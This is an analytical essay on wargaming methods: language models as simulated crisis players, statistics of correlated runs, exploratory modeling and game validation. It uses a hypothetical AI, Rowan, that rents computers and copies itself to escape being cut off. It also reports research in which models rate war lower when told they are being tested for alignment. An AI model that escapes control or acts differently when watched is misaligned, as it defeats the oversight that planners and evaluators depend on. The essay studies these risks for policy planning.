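An exercise with human opponents supports the suspicion that instructions matter. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University put 15 defense attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries against a Russia played by ChatGPT. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a five-turn crisis that began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Its prompt required the model to weigh Russian priorities and institutions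 and to subtract a penalty for escalation. The model applied pressure through coast guard vessels, a complaint to the United Nations, a ban on oil exports and staged news footage, but never made a nuclear threat.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this behavior coherent and in many ways recognizable, but too rational. Real Russian leaders, the experts said, take more risks and make more dramatic gestures. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty for escalation. Since a model told to avoid escalation did so, while one told to win a dispute used nuclear weapons, counting nuclear threats across such games would largely measure what the designers had asked for.

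The Arctic game was still useful because real officers had to react to moves they had not expected. The model invented a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché noticed that the treaty does not provide for such zones, but the participants had to argue about how to answer the claim in public. In another turn, the complaint and the footage split the participants between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in the media. The game showed that such tactics can divide allied officers, but not whether Russia would use them, and Wolfe acknowledges that validating the model's behavior remains difficult.

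### 320 games of attack or wait

A much simpler experiment, in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), isolates the effects of a game's structure. Copies of the same model play against each other, and each chooses to attack or wait. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the other waits, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then waiting while the other attacks. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

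In the baseline condition, with two players who did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in war. Letting the players exchange public messages reduced the share to 42.5 percent. Adding a third player raised it to 81.3 percent, and announcing that there would be exactly ten periods raised it to 100 percent.

Some of the increase with a third player comes from having one more player who might attack. When two copies of GPT-5 Mini played, 75 percent of games ended in war, which is what would happen if each attacked independently half the time (1 − 0.5²). A third copy that attacked equally often would raise the rate to about 88 percent (1 − 0.5³). Across all four models, this effect accounts for about 6 points of the 16-percentage-point increase. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player baseline but fought in 30 percent of three-player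 games.

The result for announced endings is more convincing because similar results appear in other games. Human players of SIGNAL used nuclear weapons more when they knew a round was the last, and GPT-5.2 changed its behavior under Payne's deadlines. These games differ in their players, rules and stakes, so they are unlikely to share all the same flaws. Together they support the claim that a known ending can make players more aggressive, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

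The models may instead have been following theory they had read. Game theory textbooks teach that cooperation breaks down when everyone knows which round is the last, because each player reasons backward from the end. Gemini wrote in its log that it would "use backward induction". Chupilkin takes the match with theory as a sign that models reproduce the mechanisms scholars have described, but models might follow the theory whether or not governments do. League and Dawson found an extreme case in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 in every run, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

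### Models compared with people

The obvious way to check models against people is to give both the same decisions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four simulations that instructors had run with groups of American MBA students. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire. Each group represented a government or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. In every simulation except the wildfire, the students then discussed the results and chose again. Six language models received the same background material and menus.

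In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would produce a match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the second-round agreement is little better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Each model had to decide for every actor, in both rounds, in a single answer. The models apparently made their second-round choices without the first-round results, which the students had. A single model choosing for China, Taiwan and the United States at once also can't misread any of them, so the exercise was closer to one analyst writing a scenario than to a game. Without a second group of students in each role, we also can't tell how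 much agreement to expect, since two groups of people might not match each other much more than half the time.

A comparison with many people in the same role avoids that last problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company develops either safely, advancing 1 step, or unsafely, advancing 1.5 steps and earning more. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, with a probability that grows with its share of unsafe rounds. If the maximum risk is 60 percent and the winner was unsafe in half the rounds, the chance of losing everything is 30 percent.

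Over the first five rounds, 340 people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time on average. Among the seven models, the rate ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one version of Gemini. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was 54 percent, close to the human average.

The players behaved differently in ways the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The people used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games. GPT-5.4-nano matched the average closely, yet about half of its games fit none of the patterns. The people's choices depended most on what the opponent had just done, while GPT-5-nano's depended most on whether it was ahead or behind.

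Simulated players that all behave like a typical person can mislead anyone estimating frequencies, because crises often depend on unusual people. Suppose one executive in ten would delete Rowan immediately, and the other nine would wait. A simulated player that behaves like a typical executive would wait in every run, so the deletion would not appear even in a thousand runs. Asking the model to play a hundred different executives might help, but only if the descriptions lead it to make each choice about as often as real executives would.

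Adding randomness to one way of playing doesn't reproduce a population of people who reason differently and learn from each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, varied the settings of one family of open models, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's words. A higher temperature spread out the models' choices, so their range could look more human. But in a repeated game in which four players decide how much to put into a common fund, people's contributions fall over the rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

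Some models may not be keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of their race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models probably do better, and this test did not include the seven models that were compared with people. Still, a sensible-looking move is weak evidence that a player understood its position.

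### What a thousand runs are worth

A thousand runs of one model may contain much less information than a thousand games with different people, because the runs all share the same player. If that model is unusually trusting, it will be unusually trusting in every run.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation *r* between runs, which is 0 when knowing one result tells you nothing about another and 1 when all the results are the same. Suppose each run has variance *v*. The average of *n* independent runs has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of runs has correlation *r*, the variance of the average becomes (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). An average of *m* independent runs would have variance *v*/*m*, and setting the two equal gives

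*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation (*r*) of only 0.1 between runs, 1,000 runs carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent runs. The first hundred are equivalent to 9.2 independent runs, so the other nine hundred add less than one. Adding more runs cannot raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 10 here. If an outcome occurs in half of the thousand runs, an analyst who treats them as independent would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 31.

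The right value of *r* depends on the question. If researchers want to know how often GPT-5 attacks in a fixed game with a fixed prompt, separate runs are independent, and a thousand of them give a very precise answer. The runs are correlated when researchers use them to draw conclusions about something wider, such as language models in general or other reasonable wordings of the prompt.

Games played by the same model can be strongly correlated. In Chupilkin's baseline games, the overall war rate was 65 percent, but the rate was 95 percent for GPT-5, 90 for Gemini, 75 for GPT-5 Mini and 0 for Sonnet. Most of the variation is therefore between models, and the correlation between two games by the same model is about 0.7. As evidence about language models in general, each model's 20 games are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent games, and all 80 games to about 6. The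 effects of changing the game's conditions varied less between models than the war rates did. Adding a third player increased the war rate for all four models, by 5 to 30 points.

Researchers should therefore use more models instead of more runs. If runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs of one model are worth about 10 independent runs, while 100 runs from each of ten unrelated models are worth about 92. In practice the gain would be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Solopova and colleagues found slightly more agreement among their six models than among the models and students together.

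Bias moves the average away from the truth, whereas correlation leaves it uncertain. Changing models doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Suppose companies train all their models to be open about mistakes, so that simulated executives conceal the Rowan incident 20 percentage points less often than real ones would. A million runs spread over a thousand models would then produce a rate 20 points too low. In League and Dawson's comparison with a butcher's thumb on the scale, weighing the meat at other shops exposes one dishonest butcher, but not if every butcher does the same. Only a comparison with something other than language models can reveal a bias that all the models share.

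### Calibrating models against people

Language models can be compared most directly with people playing the same game. Both would need the same briefing, options and news about what the other side did. The human players would also need to resemble the people whose decisions researchers want to understand, because a model that plays like students may still play differently from government ministers.

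The small number of human runs limits how precisely researchers can compare a model with people. Suppose people conceal the Rowan incident in 12 of 24 runs and a model does so in 500 of 1,000. The rates are identical, but the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between them is about 20 percentage points, almost entirely because there are only 24 human runs. Researchers therefore still need human runs, but they can reserve them for checking a model and then use the model to explore many variations of the game.

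GPT-5.4-nano's result shows that matching the average would not be enough. Researchers would also need to compare how varied the choices are, how players respond to each other, and how their behavior changes when the scenario changes. The last comparison matters most if the aim is to test policies. Researchers should also write the prompts using some scenarios and test the model on others. Otherwise, they could keep rewording the role prompt until the model reproduced results they already knew.

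An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can upset the calibration. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given five facts, including the probability of success and the expected number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding this sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and every model's rating fell.

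The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 when it was included, mainly because success and public support counted for less. So the wording can distort differences between versions of a game as well as the overall rate, and a calibration done with one prompt may not hold for another. Chupilkin tested only one unusually direct sentence, on single judgments with no opponent, but a model might also recognize a wargame as a test without being told.

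Writing in *War on the Rocks* in September 2026, League and Dawson proposed a scientific program to study simulated players, with three studies ranked by priority. The first would look for the source of escalation by having one fixed version of one model play one scenario. Players would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, and would either set their own goals or receive them. League and Dawson estimate this would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, each comparison would be between two sets of 200 runs, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. The effect they saw in their own games looked far larger, so testing their explanation would take relatively few runs, at least for that model.

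The second study would start from historical crises and change the facts step by step, to find the point at which a model's answers stop repeating the historical record and start to reflect the altered facts. The third would test whether the findings hold for other models. League and Dawson want to run the models on their own computers where possible, because a company can update its model during a study. But this would rule out some of the newest models, which may be the ones officials consult.

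None of these three studies requires human players, so the program could explain why models escalate without showing whether people would do the same. League and Dawson do list comparison with human play as one way to calibrate a model. They also suggest comparing the model's choices with the mathematically best ones, which would test its skill. But people often depart from the best strategy, and Teo cites evidence that more capable models stay closer to it. A model could therefore do very well on that test and be a worse stand-in for a person.

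Even a successful calibration would show only that a model plays a game the way certain people do. Inferring from the game how officials would act in a crisis would be as uncertain as it is when people play.

### Models that play AI systems

In the original Rowan game, a human umpire decides what Rowan, an AI system, does. A language model in that role would not be standing in for a person, so comparing it with human players would be irrelevant. League and Dawson think wargames should study AI decision-makers in their own right, especially since people and AI systems may make future decisions together.

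Payne's games are weak evidence of how a president would behave in a nuclear crisis, but better evidence of what GPT-5.2 might recommend to an adviser who described a losing position and a deadline. The games don't show whether the adviser would follow the recommendation, which researchers could study by giving human players a model to consult.

The problem of correlated runs also becomes less serious. If a company has deployed thousands of copies of one model, those copies share their tendencies, so a thousand runs of that model sample the right population. The organizers would have to use the same version, with the same instructions and tools, because a model that can only describe renting computers may behave differently from one that can actually rent them. The model may also behave better when it detects a test. If Rowan is supposed to be more capable than any existing model, the organizers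 would have to use a current model to represent a future one, with no future model to check it against.

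## Exploratory modeling as another way to read a game

Analysts worked with models they could not check long before anyone asked a language model to play Rowan. Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set sail a few days later. Lempert, in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019), recounts how skeptics at RAND challenged the advocates of combat simulations to predict the coming war. The advocates had two months, and everyone knew which forces each side had. They declined, saying their models were meant to provide "insight", and the skeptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

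Robert Lempert, who studies decision-making at RAND, thinks the skeptics should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. A planner can compare two mixes of ships under many assumptions about enemy missiles without knowing which assumption is true, and one mix may do better under nearly all of them.

Analysts could apply the same idea to a wargame instead of reading it as a forecast or a source of inspiration. A run shows what followed from one set of assumptions, and they can then ask what would have followed from others.

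### Two uses for a model

Lempert's approach is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. The Rowan crisis could involve all three. Experts may dispute whether Rowan rented the computers to pursue some goal or because of a fault in its instructions, and may be unable to say how probable either explanation is. Officials may also disagree about whether stopping Rowan justifies shutting down a company that also rents computers to hospitals. Hanley's structural indeterminacy overlaps with much of this, but deep uncertainty also includes disagreement about what would count as a good result.

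Steven Bankes, then also at RAND, distinguished two uses of models in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). A consolidative model combines what people know about a system and, once validated, can stand in for it. Analysts run an exploratory model many times to trace the consequences of different assumptions, without treating any one set as the best.

A year earlier, in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) had explained why the difference matters. Simulated wind tunnels work well in place of real ones because engineers can check them by experiment, but nobody can stage World War III several times to check a combat model. Modelers who can't check their work tend to add detail instead and mistake it for accuracy. As a warning, Bankes describes an imaginary combat model with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of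 inputs. It takes so long to set up that analysts can run only a few cases. The model eventually fails because it is too large and complex, and work on its successor begins immediately.

Bankes treats a run of an unvalidated model as a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself. The run can establish that a result follows from certain assumptions, but someone has to argue separately that those assumptions matter in the world. He compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but doesn't make it more persuasive. Hodges (1991) similarly held in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that people can make good use of models they can't validate, which he thought included almost all the central models of combat.

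Bankes was writing about computer models and set gaming aside, so reading a human game this way extends his idea. Not everyone would accept the extension. Paul Davis, a RAND analyst who has worked on joining games and models since the 1980s, noticed at a 2016 wargaming workshop that one group saw human gaming as a kind of modeling and another saw it as something very different (quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos*, 2019).

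The second group has a point, because a program given the same assumptions and random numbers always produces the same result, while a new team of players may decide differently. A run of a game therefore shows what followed from the assumptions combined with one group's decisions.

That is still enough to support a claim that something can happen, such as an order to the rental company coming too late. A large set of cases may also reveal conclusions that hold under every assumption tried. Planners can act on such a conclusion without first agreeing on probabilities.

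### Eighty-one futures

Robust decision making turns this idea into a procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it to people who face a deeply uncertain future. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions under which it fails, whereas in conventional decision analysis they first seek agreement on probabilities and then rank the options.

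The people involved begin by listing their goals, the actions open to them, the factors they are unsure about, and how all these are related. Suppose the government's plan for Rowan is to wait for the laboratory's report and then order the rental company to cut Rowan off. The goal is to do this before Rowan copies itself to computers nobody knows about. The planners choose four uncertain factors and give each of them three values:

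- the laboratory takes 1, 6 or 48 hours to report its discovery
- officials take 1, 2 or 3 hours to issue the order
- the company takes 1, 9 or 30 hours to carry it out
- Rowan needs 6, 24 or 72 hours after the discovery to copy itself elsewhere

These values can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways, and each combination is a future. In a very simple model, the plan works in a given future if the three delays add up to less than the time Rowan needs.

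Each game plays out one of these futures. Suppose the laboratory team reports after 6 hours, the government team takes 2 hours to issue the order, and the umpire rules that the company needs 9 hours and Rowan needs 24. The first three delays total 17 hours, less than Rowan's 24, so the plan works. New players might choose different delays, but if the umpire always makes the same two rulings, even a thousand games can produce only 9 of the 81 futures.

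A computer can work through all 81 futures, and in this model the plan fails in 42. The next step is to find what the failures have in common. Real studies may have too many results to inspect by eye, so analysts use scenario discovery, in which statistical algorithms search for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. With only 81 futures, an analyst can do this by hand.

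| Time Rowan needs | Failures | When the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 of 27 | Unless the laboratory and the company each take only 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 15 of 27 | If the laboratory takes 48 hours or the company takes 30 |
| 72 hours | 3 of 27 | Only if the laboratory takes 48 hours and the company takes 30 |

Lempert explains that the algorithms have to balance simplicity against accuracy. The condition "Rowan needs only 6 hours" is easy to remember, but it picks out only 24 of the 42 failures and wrongly includes 3 successes. Adding the conditions from the other two rows would catch every failure but make the description longer.

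The officials' own delay makes no difference in any of the 81 futures. According to this model, a government planning to buy its duty officers a faster alert system would do better to spend the money on getting earlier reports from laboratories or quicker action from rental companies. The planners can reach this conclusion without knowing how fast Rowan is, but it depends on their being right that officials never take more than three hours.

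### Comparing plans by regret

So far the analysis has tested only one plan. To compare several, analysts often use regret, which is how much less a plan achieves in a given future than the best plan on the list for that future. If a plan scores 60 in a future where the best plan scores 70, its regret in that future is 10.

Suppose the government is also considering two other plans. Under a standing freeze, rental companies suspend any account that matches a list of warning signs, which sometimes catches innocent customers. Under a seizure, the government takes control of all the computers involved at the first rumor. The table compares the three plans in four of the 81 futures. In all four, officials take 2 hours and the company takes 9. The scores, which are invented, run from 0 to 100 and combine how well a plan contains Rowan with how little harm it does to everyone else. Regret is in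 parentheses.

| Plan | Report after 1 hour, Rowan needs 72 | Report after 48 hours, Rowan needs 72 | Report after 1 hour, Rowan needs 24 | Report after 48 hours, Rowan needs 24 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the report | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 10 (40) | 40 |
| Standing freeze | 75 (15) | 70 (10) | 60 (10) | 40 (10) | 15 |
| Seizure | 50 (40) | 50 (30) | 50 (20) | 50 (0) | 40 |

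Waiting is the best plan in three of the four futures. The freeze is never the best plan, but it has the smallest maximum regret, so officials who chose it would never be far from the best they could have done. The seizure has the best worst case, because it scores 50 in every future.

Three reasonable criteria therefore recommend three different plans. Lempert accepts that no criterion is best in all circumstances and treats choosing one as part of defining the problem. He says analysts commonly count the futures in which a plan does well enough, for example by keeping its regret below some limit. With a limit of 15, the freeze passes in all four futures, waiting passes in three, and the seizure passes in one. But whoever chooses the limit has to weigh how much they fear a disaster compared with a string of smaller losses.

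The criteria sometimes agree. In an early study, Lempert and a colleague compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. The combination was robust whether judged by its largest regret or by the number of futures in which it did well.

Analysts can also work out how probable a future would have to be to change the decision. Let *p* be the probability of the fourth future in the table, and suppose the other three are equally likely. The average score is then 80 − 70*p* for waiting, about 68 − 28*p* for the freeze, and 50 for the seizure. Waiting is best if *p* is below 28 percent, the freeze is best between 28 and about 65 percent, and the seizure is best above that. Officials who can't agree on a value for *p* might still agree that it lies between 30 and 60 percent, which would be enough to choose the freeze.

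Last, the analysts look for a better plan than any on the list. Often this is an adaptive plan, which starts with one action and switches to another when a particular warning appears. For example, the government could normally wait for the laboratory's report, but order a freeze if it hears a rumor and the laboratory hasn't called within six hours. The analysts would then add this plan to the table and test it in the same futures.

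### What games and models can give each other

A model can't vary a factor that its builders left out. In the earlier example of the frozen company card, the laboratory's routine response to fraud led the rental company to erase the only record of what Rowan had done. The 81-futures model can't produce this result because it includes neither the company card nor the record. After watching that game, a modeler could add a fifth factor for how the laboratory handles the payments and make preserving the record a goal alongside containment.

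In *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, Davis (2017) describes trying this kind of exchange on a possible crisis in Korea. He built an initial model from theory, designed a game to explore options, criteria and uncertainties, and held it in Seoul. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but also exposed shortcomings, and he then added further options and considerations. These additions are more valuable than the confirmation, which shows that people in Seoul saw the crisis much as the model's builders did but doesn't establish that either group was right.

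He recommends this sequence mainly when a model already captures a lot of knowledge, and prefers other approaches when no good model exists or new ideas matter most. Crises caused by advanced AI seem closer to the second case, so it would usually make sense to run a game first and then build the model.

Games can also supply numbers for a model. Reddie and a colleague argue that many security problems are too complex to model from first principles and too rare to provide enough historical data, so they propose experimental wargames as a source of data on human behavior. If forty laboratory teams took between 2 and 60 hours to report, a modeler whose range for reporting delay stopped at 48 hours could reasonably extend it. This requires less trust in the players than treating their average as a forecast, because real delays only need to fall somewhere within the range.

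A model can also show which futures are worth gaming. In five of the nine combinations of the company's speed and Rowan's speed, the laboratory's decisions about reporting don't change whether the plan works. If Rowan needs 6 hours and the company takes 9, for example, the plan fails even if the laboratory calls at once. A game set in that future might be useful for practicing what to do after a failure, but it would reveal little about the value of early reporting. If Rowan needs 24 hours and the company takes 9, the plan's success depends on how long the laboratory waits. That is a much better setting for a game, because the model can't determine how long frightened executives will wait.

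In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want analysts to develop models, simulations and games together as families. They also discuss giving players decision aids that draw on exploratory simulation, history and earlier games. In the Rowan game, such an aid might be a single page showing when the plan fails. It would probably help a government team avoid obvious mistakes, but the team might then watch only for dangers the modelers had already thought of. The organizers could test this by giving the page to half of the teams.

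Davis and Bracken think AI could help players understand how an adversary sees a situation, including what the adversary gets wrong. Davis had worked on this problem decades earlier. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) insist that analysts develop at least two models of the opponent and keep them in use until the decision. They also assume that opponents may become unreasonably willing to take risks as they grow unhappier with their situation. For Rowan, one model might describe laboratory executives who report an incident early to protect their reputation, and another might describe executives who have already lost money and conceal the incident, hoping to recover their losses. If a plan works against only one of these laboratories, the government should know about that weakness.

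Passing results from a game to a model can also create false confidence. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an advocacy think tank in Washington, held a tabletop exercise and then trained a language model on its data. One conclusion was that the use of nuclear weapons within a region would not automatically lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. The simulations were supposed to "test, extend, and substantiate" the framework that came out of the exercise. They could extend it to new cases, but a model trained on the exercise will tend to repeat its participants' mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

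### ROMANCER

Exploratory modeling at RAND grew out of the automated wargames of the 1980s. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) presented automation as a way to analyze many scenarios instead of a few. The National Academies later noted that the technology of the time was not powerful enough for what Davis and Winnefeld had in mind.

A recent descendant of that work deals with nuclear escalation. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which software agents represent the people and organizations that make decisions in a crisis. ROMANCER represents military operations in much less detail than the older RAND system did and concentrates on how decision-makers think, feel and deal with each other. Analysts change the assumptions about decision-making, let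 the agents interact in a simulated environment, and see how the risk of escalation changes.

Geist and colleagues built it partly because they think wargames are too expensive, hard to reproduce, and hard to use for representing a world with several nuclear powers. They designed it to flag strategies that carry a higher risk of escalation than people would expect, for example because one side misperceives the other. They did not design it to identify good strategies or to predict what particular leaders will do or how particular scenarios will end.

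This is a sensible and fairly modest aim, but a warning that one strategy is riskier than another still contains a forecast, as does advice drawn from a game. The forecast may be wrong if the agents misread each other in ways that real leaders don't. Geist and colleagues' published outputs are notional, so they illustrate how the method works but aren't yet evidence about any actual strategy. For now, a warning from such a model is best treated as a reason to examine a strategy more closely, perhaps by having people play it.

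### Who chooses the futures

Critics can object that people still choose the futures, so Schelling's point about things that would never occur to someone also applies to modelers. The results also depend on the values the planners choose. If they had thought officials might take up to 30 hours to issue the order, and had tested that instead of 3 hours, the plan would have failed in 49 futures instead of 42. The officials' delay would also have mattered a great deal, and the advice not to buy a faster alert system would have been wrong.

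Bankes concedes that analysts can't run every plausible model and must use judgment to choose cases. But those judgments are at least visible. Anyone who thinks officials could take 30 hours can change the number and rerun the model in seconds, whereas replaying a game with a different ruling means bringing everyone back. Lempert also advises including futures that match the views of groups who disagree, so that no group can dismiss the result because its view was left out. None of this helps with a factor that everyone has overlooked, which is a good reason to keep playing games with people who don't think like the modelers.

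Another objection is that people may mistake a count of futures for a probability. The plan fails in 42 of 81 futures, or 52 percent, and a reader may conclude that it has a 52 percent chance of failing. That would be true only if all 81 futures were equally likely, which nobody has claimed. The same 81 results give other figures under other assumptions. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Rowan needs 6 hours, a 15 percent chance that it needs 24, and an 80 percent chance that it needs 72, with everything else equally likely. The plan then has a 22 percent chance of failing. If the chances of 6 and 72 hours are swapped, the plan has an 80 percent chance of failing.

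One answer is to avoid probabilities and report only the conditions under which the plan fails. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* argues that assigning probabilities under deep uncertainty can hide how little people know. But counting the futures in which each plan is best has the same effect as giving those futures equal probabilities. Waiting was the best plan in three of the four futures in the regret table. If the planners had split the fourth future into three almost identical versions, the seizure would have been best in three of six, tied with waiting, although nothing about the crisis had changed.

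Largest regret doesn't have this problem, because copying a future doesn't change the maximum, but a single far-fetched future can decide the result. Lempert describes another method, in which analysts take a set of plausible probability distributions and count how many favor each plan. This at least makes the probabilities explicit, though people still have to choose the set. Whichever method analysts use, "the plan fails if Rowan needs 24 hours and the laboratory waits two days" is more useful to officials than "the plan fails in 52 percent of futures". Officials can try to find out how fast such a model could copy itself, and they can require laboratories to report sooner.

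## Verification and validation when people are part of the model

An official who relied on the 81-futures model would want to know whether anyone had checked it. In Instruction 5000.61, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) requires its organizations to verify and validate the models and simulations that support their decisions, and to accredit each one for a specific intended use.

Verification means checking whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. In the Rowan game, the order to cut Rowan off is supposed to work on a roll of three or more. If the printed rules require four or more, the order's chance of working drops from two in three to one in two. Anyone who compares the rules with the design can catch this mistake without knowing anything about rental companies.

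Validation means determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". For this rule, the checker would need evidence about how often rental companies obey such orders within six hours. Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Someone in authority makes that decision, and may accept a model with known faults if they don't matter for that purpose.

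So nobody can validate a game once and for all. The two-in-three chance can be wrong without harm if trainers want duty officers to practice recovering from a failed order. But if a minister wants to know whether such orders work better than a standing freeze, the answer could depend on that number. DoD expects a statement of intended use to cover the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model, and what kind of output it will produce. For the Rowan game, the statement might be "to find gaps in the government's night procedures by having eight officials play once and listing the gaps". Quoting a percentage from that game later would be a different use.

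The instruction doesn't mention wargames, but its definition of a model is broad enough to cover a game's data and rules. It lists "human in the loop events" among the ways to apply a model but doesn't explain how to validate the humans.

### Taking a game apart

CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, and the Naval War College studied how professional games fail. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) define a pathology as the reason a game misses its objectives, if a game could have met them. They first listed 21 pathologies by recalling games that had gone wrong. Because a list built from memory has no theory behind it and may be incomplete, they switched to checking a game's elements one at a time.

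They list ten elements: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. The list makes it harder to overlook a mundane fault. For example, if the two Rowan teams can hear each other through a partition, the game can't produce the misunderstandings that separate rooms are meant to allow.

The method tests whether a game achieved its organizers' goals, not whether it resembles the world. Weuve and colleagues accept that winning support for a military doctrine can be a suitable objective if the audience respects gaming. A game that won that support would be "healthy" by their definition even if the doctrine was bad. They acknowledge that a healthy game can still have harmful side effects.

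Testing for resemblance requires different methods for different parts.

| Part | Available tests | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario data | Compare the data with records; ask independent experts to review them | The records may come from different conditions |
| Rules and models | Playtest them; compare their results with trials, past events and other rule sets | They may fit the past but miss a new weapon or tactic |
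| Adjudication | Give the same moves to several umpires, or to one umpire twice, and count the differences | All the umpires may share a mistaken belief |
| Players | Check their expertise and conflicts of interest; compare different groups in the same role | None of them may decide as the real officials would |
| Analysis | Trace each finding to a recorded move or discussion; have a second analyst work from the same notes | An accurate account of the game may still be false of the world |

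Playtesting is mostly useful for verification. The Air Force Research Laboratory runs small games of about 24 people to check whether scientists have described a new weapon clearly enough for both sides to use it and for umpires to rule on it. Such a game can show that the description is complete, but not that the weapon will work.

The analysis of a game needs its own check because reports can attribute ideas to players who never had them. Downes-Martin and colleagues list this problem among the barriers to a useful game. Participants also interpret the same game differently, as Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

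The most demanding test of a whole game is to compare it with later events. This works only if the real crisis resembles the one in the game, and it may become impossible if planners act on the result, as they did after Grierson's game.

### Errors in declassified games

John Curry, who has republished many old professional wargames, compared the rules for the same shot in four army games from the late Cold War (*Professional Wargaming*, 2020). In each, a Soviet T-62 tank fires at a stationary British Chieftain tank from 750 meters. The chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain was 96 percent in a British game, 69 percent in the American game *Firefight*, 50 percent in the Canadian game *Contact!* and 6 percent in the American game *Dunn Kempf*.

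The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the British one is for a single shot and the others are for turns of 30 or 40 seconds. But *Contact!* and *Dunn Kempf* both use 30-second turns. If a Chieftain stays in view for five turns, it has a 73 percent chance of surviving in *Dunn Kempf* (0.94⁵) and a 3 percent chance in *Contact!* (0.5⁵). An officer could learn from *Dunn Kempf* that staying in view is fairly safe, and from *Contact!* that it will almost certainly get the tank destroyed.

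At least one of the two games must be badly wrong, though comparing them can't show which. Agreement wouldn't have shown that either was right. Both reduce the attacker's chance by 10 percent when the target is partly hidden behind a slope, but *Contact!* was developed from *Dunn Kempf*, so the number may have been carried over.

Checking a wargame's rules against records is only useful if the records reflect battle conditions. Curry cites research that found shooting to be ten times worse in realistic exercises than on a firing range, and ten times worse again in battle. If so, a weapon that hits 60 percent of the time on the range would hit about 0.6 percent of the time in battle, and rules that copied the range data exactly would overstate its hit rate by a factor of a hundred.

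Some errors are omissions. While playing a hobby game that tracked supplies, Curry noticed that the Warsaw Pact didn't have enough trucks to support an invasion of Western Europe. A Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles before 1973, compared with 1,500 in 1980, and he calculates that an earlier attack would have run out of supplies in three days. The British and American professional games he could examine from the period did not include this weakness. His three-day figure also comes from a simple model, but a reviewer could have asked about the trucks at the time.

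Curry also compared the Naval War College's 1936 rules with the Pacific war. The rules gave aircraft a minor role, omitted convoys and assumed that most gun battles would take place by day. They also lacked Japan's long-range torpedo, which American intelligence didn't know about. These differences weaken Nimitz's claim that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. But Curry concedes that rules have to cover many situations, and that judging the games fairly would also require their results and reports.

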